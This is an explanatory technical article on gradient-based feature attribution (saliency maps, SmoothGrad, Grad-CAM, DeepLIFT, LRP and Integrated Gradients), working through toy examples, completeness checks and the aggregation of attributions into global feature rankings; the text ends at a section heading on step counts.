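# Integrated Gradients and saliency maps: attributing a model's output to its inputs, and averaging the results into global feature importance

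## What an attribution is and what it can be asked

Feature attribution methods divide a machine learning model's output on one example among the inputs that produced it. A bank can use one to see how much of an applicant's credit score came from income and how much from existing debt, and an eye clinic can see which parts of a retinal photograph raised a predicted disease grade. Many of these methods use gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. A saliency map displays the slopes directly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes between a reference input and the example. Analysts often average the results over many examples to rank the features for a whole dataset.

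### The model as a function

Attribution methods treat a trained model as a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a single number F(x). Each entry in the list is a feature, such as a pixel or a column of a table. In a language model, the natural feature is a token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model represents as a vector. An analyst can also treat an activation inside the network as an input and attribute the output to it.

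Most models return several numbers, so the analyst has to pick one to attribute. In a regression it is the predicted quantity, such as a price. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit of the class in question. The choice matters because a feature can have a steep effect on the logit and almost no visible effect on the probability. In a two-class model, for example, a logit of 12 corresponds to a probability of 0.999994, and raising the logit to 13 adds only about four millionths to that probability. With three or more classes, the probability of one class can also rise merely because the logit of another fell.

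For the function F(x) = x² at x = 3, increasing x by 0.1 and dividing the change in the output by 0.1 gives 6.1. A step of 0.01 gives 6.01, and the ratio approaches 6 as the step shrinks. That limit is the derivative, the slope of the function at that point. With several features, changing one while holding the others fixed gives the slope for that feature, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. A positive entry means that a small increase in that feature raises the output. The gradient depends on the point (at x = 1 the slope of x² is 2), and it holds only for small changes. Going from 3 to 4 raises x² by 7 rather than 6, which is why the statistics paper *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models* distinguishes finite comparisons from derivatives. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the slopes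 for every pixel, so software does not need to change the features one by one.

### Three questions about a feature

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to a feature as its share of the output for one example. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of a model F at an input x as a list of each feature's contribution to the prediction, relative to a reference input x′ called the baseline. They require a baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and a model needs some input to represent the absence of the cause. Other authors use the word more loosely for any score per feature, including raw gradients. This causes problems only when someone ranks features by the scores, because "importance" can refer to at least three different questions, and their answers can rank the same features in opposite orders.

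We can see this in a model with two features, F = 2a + 0.1b. When a = 1 and b = 100, the output is 12.

Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a feature moved slightly, and the gradient measures it. The gradient is 2 for a and 0.1 for b, so the output is twenty times as sensitive to a as to b.

A feature's contribution is how much of the output's difference from a reference belongs to that feature. If the reference is a = 0, b = 0, where the output is 0, the difference to divide is 12. Feature a moved by 1 at a slope of 2, which accounts for 2 of the 12, and feature b moved by 100 at a slope of 0.1, which accounts for the other 10. By this measure, b ranks first, with five times the contribution of a.

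Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where to put the next dollar, while the products, $105,000 and $10,000, show how much each investment contributed to the final $115,000. (The paper prints the second product as $1,000, but its own total requires $10,000.) Both answers are correct, but an investor who used the products to decide where to put the next dollar would choose the first investment and earn less.

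Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, which *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, uses to distinguish them. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. Changing a feature's units can therefore change a ranking by sensitivity. If b is recorded in hundreds, its value in the example becomes 1 and its coefficient becomes 10. The ranking flips to 10 for b against 2 for a, although the model behaves the same. The contributions are still 10 for b and 2 for a. So a ranking by raw gradients means little unless the features share a scale, as pixels do and the columns of a table usually don't.

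A feature's contribution is defined only relative to a reference, as an example from the same study shows. The example takes F = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so the output is more sensitive to X₁. The study gives X₂ the larger contribution because its term equals 1 while the other equals 0. But if the reference is zero for both features, the reference and the input are the same point, so each feature contributes 0. Getting the study's answer by comparing two inputs requires a reference value of X₂ whose cosine is 0, such as π/2.

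The remaining question is how much worse the model would predict without the feature. Measuring this predictive value, unlike the other two quantities, requires true outcomes as well as a model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) define it precisely in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They withhold a feature by averaging the model's output over the values that feature could take, given the remaining features, and then compare the model's error with and without it.

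In the two-feature model, let a be 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of b, and let the true outcome equal F, so that the full model makes no error. Without a, the model has to replace 2a, which is either 0 or 2, with its average of 1. Its prediction is then always off by 1, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. The increase in error from removing b depends on how b varies in the data.

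| Score | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a = 1, b = 100 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Contribution from zero at a = 1, b = 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Predictive value if b is always 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive value if b is 0 or 100 with equal chance | 1 | 25 |
| Predictive value if b is 0 or 100 but the true outcome is 2a + 5 | 1 | −25 |

If b never varies, withholding it doesn't make the predictions worse, even though b supplies 10 of the 12 units of output in every example with a = 1. In the last row, b has no bearing on the outcome but the model uses it anyway, so withholding b improves the predictions. Its contribution at the example is still 10, which is correct because the model adds 10 on account of b. Under this definition, as Covert and colleagues note, even a feature the model ignores can have predictive value when it is correlated with one the model uses.

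Each feature's contribution is easy to identify in a linear model, but harder when features interact. Let F = a × b, with a = 2, b = 3 and zero as the reference, so the output is 6. Setting either a or b to zero removes all 6 units, so crediting each feature with the effect of its removal gives 12 units of credit for 6 units of output. Some rule has to divide the joint effect between them. Ancona and colleagues prove that five common ways of computing contributions, including Integrated Gradients, give identical results on a linear model with a zero baseline. On nonlinear models, none of the five can match the effect of removing a group of features for every possible group, so the choice of method matters as well as the choice of question.

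In a trained network, sensitivity can be a poor stand-in for contribution. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared the two on a small network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation toy model of chaotic weather. At 500 states of the system, they scored each of the three inputs for each of the three outputs. The gradients had a correlation of between −0.08 and 0.02 with a group of contribution scores that includes gradient × input, the product of each slope and its feature's value. With the signs dropped, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. This is one system with three variables, and the gap will be wider or narrower elsewhere.

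### One prediction or a whole dataset

All three questions can be about a single prediction or a dataset. Local importance is importance for one prediction, such as the part a blood test played in one patient's diagnosis. Global importance is importance across all the patients. According to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), most global attribution methods average a local score over examples, while another group compares the model's performance before and after controlling for the feature. Averaging local scores doesn't change what they measure, so an average of gradients (sensitivity) or of contributions doesn't measure a feature's predictive value.

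Averaging contributions is decades older than Integrated Gradients. The statistician Ulrike Grömping describes a measure for linear regression called "level importance", which Achen advocated in 1982. It is a feature's coefficient multiplied by its mean. If a averages 0.5 and b averages 50, their level importances in the two-feature model are 1 and 5, the same as their average contributions from a baseline of zero.

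Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, so it is safer to identify an attribution by its formula than by its name. Ancona and colleagues use "local attribution" for sensitivity and "global attribution" for contribution, even when both concern one example. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), on language models, reserves "saliency" for contribution, although a saliency map in the usual sense shows gradients.

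### The model and the world

An attribution describes the model, which may have learned something other than what causes the outcome in the world. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has a disease, and one input is whether the patient receives the standard drug for it. The drug will get a large positive attribution, but withdrawing it will not cure the disease. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that ordinary supervised models exploit associations, whatever their origin. It adds that intervening on one variable in the world may change other variables too, whereas a gradient holds all the other features fixed.

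Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study how a model's prediction changes when an analyst replaces a feature's value with a baseline value. They class this change as an association, though the procedure can look like an experiment. They also work out the conditions under which the change does indicate a direct cause. Those conditions limit causal interpretation when relevant features are unobserved, which is hard to rule out in most applied datasets.

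Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution supports without strong extra assumptions. The first is that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which is the same mistake as in the drug example. The second is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. This is false in the two-feature model, where b has an attribution of 10 but raising it by one unit changes the output by 0.1. The third, that a feature caused the prediction, is less clearly wrong. Setting b to zero lowers F from 12 to 2, so in a reasonable sense b produced 10 units, as long as readers understand that the claim is about F and a comparison with zero.

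Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that a model's attributions match the real system. Higgs and colleagues could check their network against the equations that generate the Lorenz system, which few applications allow. The network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in held-out data, yet its sensitivities and contributions could differ most from the physically derived ones where it forecast best.

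### The order of work

To produce a global feature ranking from gradients, an analyst should start with the model's output, because every later number is a slope or a share of it. The next step is to compute the gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to each feature at each example and are used to calculate contributions. Contributions also require a baseline, which the analyst should choose before integrating because the integration runs from the baseline to the example. The analyst should then test whether the attributions for each example add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the example, and whether they depend on what the model learned. These tests should come before averaging, because averaging meaningless scores still produces an orderly ranking. The most important choice in averaging is whether to keep the signs. The final ranking should also be tested,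 for instance by withholding the top features and measuring how the predictions change.

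## Saliency maps: reading importance from the gradient

A saliency map shows how sensitive one output is to each part of one input. To make one for an image, an analyst runs the network forward on the image and chooses an output, usually the logit of the predicted class. A single backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the slope of that output with respect to each input number. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the analyst has to turn each pixel's three slopes into one brightness value before drawing the map.

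Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the largest absolute value among a pixel's three slopes. The online article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), whose maps show Integrated Gradients, adds a pixel's three scores and then takes the absolute value. If the slopes are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, the first rule gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.1, so the choice of rule can change how the pixels rank.

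Dropping the signs makes sense for photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball. The gradient is positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, though both are evidence of a ball. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is worth keeping because it is informative. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map would otherwise be almost black.

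The idea is older than its use on deep image networks. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of a class probability to explain a single prediction. In one test, they trained a classifier on a classic dataset of iris measurements to separate the species *versicolor* from two others. The gradients showed that *setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* by their smaller petals, and *virginica* flowers by their larger ones. A single score for petal size across the dataset would hide that difference.

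Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep networks by extending an idea from linear models, where pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights. Close to any one image, a deep network is roughly linear, with the gradient as its weights. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. They took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30 per cent as a sample of the background's, and a colour-segmentation program used these samples to separate the object from the background. In a 2013 competition, this gave an error of 46.4 per cent. The winner's error was 29.9 per cent, but it was trained on object locations and their network was not. The maps therefore contain information about where the object is, though the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

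### Multiplying the gradient by the input

The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model without an intercept, F = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, the slopes are the weights, so each product is exactly what its feature adds, and the products sum to the output. This calculation gave the contributions of 2 and 10 in the earlier model, F = 2a + 0.1b. Adding an intercept of 5 raises the output to 17, but the products still sum to 12 because they measure the change from the output when all inputs are zero, so the intercept isn't attributed to any feature.

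Gradient × input can be far off when the function is curved. For F = x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, twice the output of 9. The slope rises from 0 to 6 as x goes from 0 to 3, but gradient × input applies the final slope to the whole distance. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient × input as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step.

Gradient × input implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Recoding the data changes which brightness serves as the baseline. For example, if a model computes F = 2a from a pixel's brightness a, which runs from 0 to 1, then an equivalent model for a′ = a − 1, which runs from −1 to 0, computes F = 2a′ + 2. For a white pixel, the gradient is 2 in both models, but gradient × input is 2 in the first and 0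 in the second. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrated this with two handwritten-digit networks that used these two encodings. Their plain gradients were identical, but their gradient × input results differed. In a table with standardised columns, zero is each column's mean, which is often easier to justify as a baseline.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also tends to make the map sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

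### Where the output has gone flat

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function with a single ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show how gradients can fail. The function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that.

| x | f(x) | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
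| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 2 the output has risen from 0 to 1, and only x could have raised it, yet both scores are 0. This problem, called saturation, arises because the scores measure sensitivity, and nudging x at 2 changes nothing. They therefore miss x's contribution to the output. Saturation can also reverse a ranking. If the model is f(x) + 0.1b with x = 2 and b = 1, b ranks first on both scores, although x supplied 1 of the 1.1 units of output.

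Saturation also occurs in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a black picture gradually brightens into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the finished photograph is taken on the flat part of the curve.

Probabilities flatten sooner than logits, as in the earlier example with a logit of 12. In a two-class model, this shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking within one prediction stays the same. But in an average over many predictions, confident predictions would contribute almost nothing.

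### Gradients that differ between near-identical inputs

Raw saliency maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this is because the slopes fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. They added imperceptible noise to an image and tracked one pixel's slopes along the line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the slopes changed markedly.

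For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope, 1 + cos(1000x), swings between 0 and 2 each time x moves by about 0.003. The gradient at a single point can therefore be anything from 0 to 2, even though the function's average slope over much larger distances is about 1.

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the same input:

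SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇F(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

With σ = 0.01 in the small function, the oscillation averages out almost completely, and 50 samples typically give a slope within about 0.1 of the correct 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a σ of 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 samples. Each sample requires one backward pass.

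Sarpong and Commey note that if the gradients keep their signs, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a different function, the model averaged over the noise. This gives it a clear meaning, but one that depends on the noise level the analyst chooses. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some noisy copies fall outside the valid input range, for example with pixels brighter than white, which adds new noise to the map.

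Smoothing does little to fix saturation. In the function from the table, 10 per cent noise on a range of 0 to 2 means σ = 0.2. A noisy copy of x = 2 reaches the sloping part only if it lands at least five standard deviations away, which happens about three times in ten million.

The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

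### Methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation changes which slopes pass back through each ReLU. An ordinary backward pass lets a slope through if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. An earlier method, DeconvNet, lets it through if the slope itself is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both conditions. Suppose three ReLUs had inputs of 3, −2 and 4, and the slopes arriving from the layer above are −1, 5 and 2. The ordinary pass sends back −1, 0 and 2, DeconvNet sends back 0, 5 and 2, and guided backpropagation sends back 0, 0 and 2. Guided backpropagation often produces the sharpest maps, but discarding negative slopes can remove real effects. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope arriving at the ReLU is always −1, so guided backpropagation gives x a score of 0 everywhere, even at x = 0.5, where the true slope is 1. Smilkov and colleagues found it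 the weakest of the methods they compared at separating two objects in the same image.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. Each of the layer's feature maps is a coarse grid recording where the layer detected one learned pattern. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the method averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. If two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a location with activations 4 and 3 scores 1.4, and a location with activations 1 and 5 scores −0.5, which becomes 0. The result shows regions rather than pixels. Noisy or saturated gradients remain a problem because the method still depends on derivatives, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

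DeepLIFT replaces the slope at each unit with the ratio of the unit's change in output to its change in input, both measured from a baseline. In the saturation function, as x rises from its baseline of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the ratio for the whole function is also 0.5. Multiplying it by the change of 2 in x attributes the function's full rise of 1 to x. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

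Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value backwards through the network instead of slopes. Each unit divides its share of the output, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass. If two inputs contributed 6 and −2 to a unit with a value and relevance of 4, the basic rule sends back 6 and −2. A variant that counts only positive contributions sends back 4 and 0. On ReLU networks, the basic rule comes close to gradient × input. In the Lorenz experiment, Higgs and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.95 between gradient × input and two LRP rules, against 0.68 for the positive-only variant. Whether LRP avoids saturation depends on the rule, although Sundararajan and colleagues group it with DeepLIFT as a method that does. At x = 2 in the saturation function, the ReLU's value is 0, so the basic rule sends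 nothing back to x and assigns the whole output to the constant 1.

### The same function added to every logit

Another objection to reading importance from the gradient is that a logit's gradient can change without changing the classifier's probabilities, even when the gradient is smooth and far from any flat region. The softmax function computes each probability by dividing the exponential of that class's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies every exponential by e to the power g(x), which cancels in the division. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

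A saliency map computed from a logit can give the highest rank to a feature that has no effect on any class probability. Suppose a two-class model has inputs a and b and logits 2a and 0. The gradient of the first logit is 2 for a and 0 for b. Adding 5b to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, which still depend only on a, but the gradient of the first logit is now 2 for a and 5 for b, so the map would rank b first.

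The problem extends beyond saliency maps, because any attribution of a single logit will credit b with its share of the added function. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image network, without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the altered logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever class the network assigned. The problem may also arise without deliberate tampering. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

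The argument proves only that logit gradients can be unrelated to the classification, not that they usually are. In ordinary networks they often do pick out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits can also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, in which case the gradient points towards a more typical image of the class. They trained variants of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that improved or worsened this image model. When they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients, accuracy held up best in the variants with the better image model and worst in the variant with the worse one.

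Their second experiment used each variant's gradients to choose which pixels to replace for the standard network. Gradients from the better variants identified that network's dispensable pixels more reliably than its own gradients did. This could be partly because networks trained on the same photographs rely on similar pixels. Still, a good score on such a test doesn't show that a map's quality comes from the model it is supposed to explain. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

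The added function doesn't change the gradient of the probability or of the training loss, so either could be used instead. But these gradients shrink towards zero when the model is confident, and noise can then dominate them. They also measure something slightly different, because they depend on how a feature affects the other classes' logits. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes features that raise a class's logit but raise the other logits more. If a feature adds 1 to the logit for "cat" and 3 to the logit for "dog" in a two-class model, it raises the cat logit but lowers the cat probability.

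In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient methods gave considerably different results for the two outputs and located the relevant region better from logits. An analyst can keep that advantage by attributing the difference between two logits. In the example above, the added function cancels because (2a + 5b) − 5b = 2a. The difference also doesn't flatten merely because the probability is close to 1.

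### When one backward pass is enough

If the model is close to linear between the reference and the input, the gradient is nearly constant along the path, and integrating it adds little. Recent comparisons suggest that treating the model as linear is sometimes accurate enough for tabular data. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained networks on artificial tables with 20 features, most of them noise, and compared each method's feature ranking with one derived from the formula that generated the data. Integrated Gradients used the column means as its baseline. These were zero, so it had the same reference as gradient × input.

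| Task | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.521 | 0.559 | 0.642 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.511 |
| Interactions | 0.431 | 0.432 | 0.466 |
| Approximate time per dataset | 0.01 s | 2 s | 33 s |

The first three rows give the average rank correlation with the reference ranking, where 1 is perfect. SHAP, a family of methods that averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features could be added, scored higher than both gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. On the two nonlinear tasks, Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient × input despite using 200 times as much computation. However, the reference ranking for those tasks was made by applying gradient × input to the generating formula, which may favour that method. The ranking also describes the formula rather than the trained network, so the correlations may fall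 below 1 partly because of errors in the network rather than in the attributions.

Katakam also averaged the attributions into global feature rankings for two real tabular datasets, on income and credit-card default. To test the rankings, Katakam replaced the top-ranked features with their means, retrained the network, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The areas for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were 0.3942 and 0.3940 on the income data, and 0.3834 and 0.3813 on the credit-card data. All five methods were within 0.01 of one another on each dataset, so the test gives little reason to use a ranking that needs more computation on these datasets. The test may also not be sensitive enough to detect a real difference.

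For images, smoothing appears to help more than integration. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared methods on one measure of how well a map matches the model's behaviour, where lower is better. Plain gradients scored 5.91 and Integrated Gradients 5.83, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, while DeepLIFT scored 5.29 and SmoothGrad 5.17. There is some evidence for the opposite in language models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to find the tokens that most influence a model's output, compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. It found Integrated Gradients the most reliable, both for text-only models and for models that also take images.

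The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients often score poorly on tests that remove features, while occlusion generally scores well. Occlusion hides parts of the input and records the change in output, which is similar to what these tests do, so they may be biased in its favor.

Because the results depend so much on the model and the test, it makes sense to check whether gradient × input works on one's own model before computing integrated gradients. An analyst can compare the sum of gradient × input with F(x) − F(0) on a sample of examples, which takes one backward pass per example and one extra evaluation of the model at zero. For F = x² at x = 3, the sum is 18 and F(x) − F(0) is 9, which rules out gradient × input as a substitute for this function. A close match is encouraging but not conclusive, because errors in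 different features can cancel in the sum.

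## Computing Integrated Gradients step by step

Gradient × input applies the slope at the finished example to the whole distance from zero, even if the slope was different along the way. Integrated Gradients (IG) takes the straight line from the baseline x′ to the example x, averages each feature's slope along that line, and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

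Here α is the fraction of the line covered, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i. The integral is an average because α runs over an interval of length 1. For F = x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the slope at fraction α is 6α, which averages 3. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives 9, the full output, whereas gradient × input gave 18.

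### Where the formula comes from

Along the line, the output depends only on α, so we can write it as g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). If α grows by a small amount h, feature i moves by h(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and this changes the output by about that distance times the feature's slope. Adding up the features and dividing by h gives the chain rule:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating the slope of g from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side one feature at a time gives IG₁, IG₂ and so on. The two results must be equal, so

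Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues note that it requires the model's output to be continuous but allows its slopes to jump, only at isolated places, as they do in networks built from ReLUs.

The formula also splits the joint effect between a and b in F = a × b, where a = 2, b = 3 and the baseline is zero. The slope for a is the current value of b, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so a gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for b is the current value of a, which averages 1, so b gets 3 × 1 = 3. The total is 6, whereas crediting each feature with the effect of removing it gave 12.

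Completeness depends on both multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ and averaging the slope evenly along the line. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, has a setting that skips the multiplication. The resulting attributions are average slopes, which measure sensitivity and generally don't add up to the change in output. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that the attributions also generally don't add up to that change when some parts of the line get more weight than others. For x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, averaging over only the second half of the line gives a slope of 4.5 and an attribution of 13.5 instead of 9.

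### The calculation

A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points. Once the analyst has chosen an output and a baseline, the calculation has five steps:

1. Make m copies of the input, each at a different fraction α of the way from the baseline to the example.
2. Run the copies through the model as a batch and compute the gradient of the chosen output at each one.
3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
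4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is large, increase m and repeat.

Sundararajan and colleagues place the points at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, the right-hand ends of m equal intervals. With m = 1 and a zero baseline, the result is gradient × input.

Consider the saturation function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, where gradient × input gave 0. The slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so the exact average slope is 0.5 and the exact attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With 10 steps, the right endpoints are 0.2, 0.4, …, 2.0. Four of them lie below 1. The fifth is exactly 1, where the ReLU's input is 0 and software normally takes its derivative to be 0. The average slope is therefore 4/10 and the attribution is 0.8. With 100 steps, 49 points lie below 1, so the attribution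 is 0.98.

The midpoint rule uses the centre of each interval instead. With 10 steps the centres are 0.1, 0.3, …, 1.9, and five of them lie below 1, so the attribution is exactly 1.0.

| Rule | Steps | f(x), from 0 to 2 | x², from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | – | 1 | 9 |
| Right endpoint | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Right endpoint | 10 | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| Right endpoint | 100 | 0.98 | 9.09 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 1.0 | 9 |
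| Midpoint | 11 | 0.91 | 9 |

The midpoint rule's accuracy on the saturation function was partly luck. With 11 steps, its middle point lands on the bend and the result falls to 0.91. On x², the right-endpoint error is inversely proportional to the number of steps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found the same rate for a variant of IG that follows causal paths, with the completeness error roughly halving when the steps doubled.

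Libraries mostly use more accurate rules than the right-endpoint sum. Xplique uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each interval. Its *Integrated Gradients* documentation describes this rule as more accurate than a left-endpoint sum. Captum defaults to Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and weights them unequally. With n points, it is exact if the slope along the line is a polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. That guarantee doesn't extend to ReLU networks, because their slopes jump.

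### What the completeness check can miss

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in step 5 equals the numerical error in the integral of g′. The check therefore measures the error in the sum of the attributions, and can miss errors in individual attributions that cancel. Suppose F = f(a) − f(b), where f is the saturation function and both features go from 0 to 2. The exact attributions are 1 and −1, and the output doesn't change. The right-endpoint rule with 10 steps gives 0.8 and −0.8. Both are 20 per cent too small in magnitude, but they sum to zero, so the gap is zero. With a single step, both attributions are 0 and the gap is still zero.

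Similar cancellation could occur in real networks. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) plots the target logit of Inception-v3, an image classifier, along the line from a grey baseline to a photograph. The logit rises mostly in the first third of the line and is nearly constant after that. Where the logit is flat, the features' weighted slopes add up to about zero, but the separate slopes may still be large. Individual pixels can therefore gain or lose attribution along the last two-thirds of the line while the total barely changes.

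A more demanding test is to increase the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for a related method that attributes an output to paths through a network. On 1,012 images, it compared each path's contribution with its value at 512 steps. The completeness error was below 1 per cent of the output change even at the smallest settings. At 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. The lists of top-ranked paths also overlapped by more than 0.9 with the 512-step lists on the vast majority of images. The overlap is the most useful of these figures for someone producing a ranking, because it shows whether more steps would change the order.

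The acceptable size of the gap depends on the scale of the output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap with the magnitude of the output. The change F(x) − F(x′) is a more relevant comparison, since the attributions should add up to it, but it can be near zero, as it was for f(a) − f(b). In that case, the sum of the absolute attributions is a better reference.

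The check also has to be run on every example in a dataset. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, ordinary IG had a median absolute gap of 0.003 on a dataset with 6,941 features, but the largest gap was about 200,000 times the smallest. A median or average can hide a few badly computed examples, which could distort a global ranking if their attributions are large.

A small completeness gap shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the explanation is right. In the model F = 2a + 0.1b with a = 1 and b = 100, a baseline of zero for both features gives attributions of 2 and 10. If the baseline for b is 100 instead, the attributions are 2 and 0. Both calculations have a gap of zero, yet they rank the features in opposite orders. Completeness would also hold for a network with random weights. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a measure of a language model's uncertainty to its prompt, distinguishes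 accurate calculations from correct explanations. Its original synthetic data could support checks of the attribution calculations, but could not establish that the attributions reliably recovered meaningful evidence.

### How many steps, and what they cost

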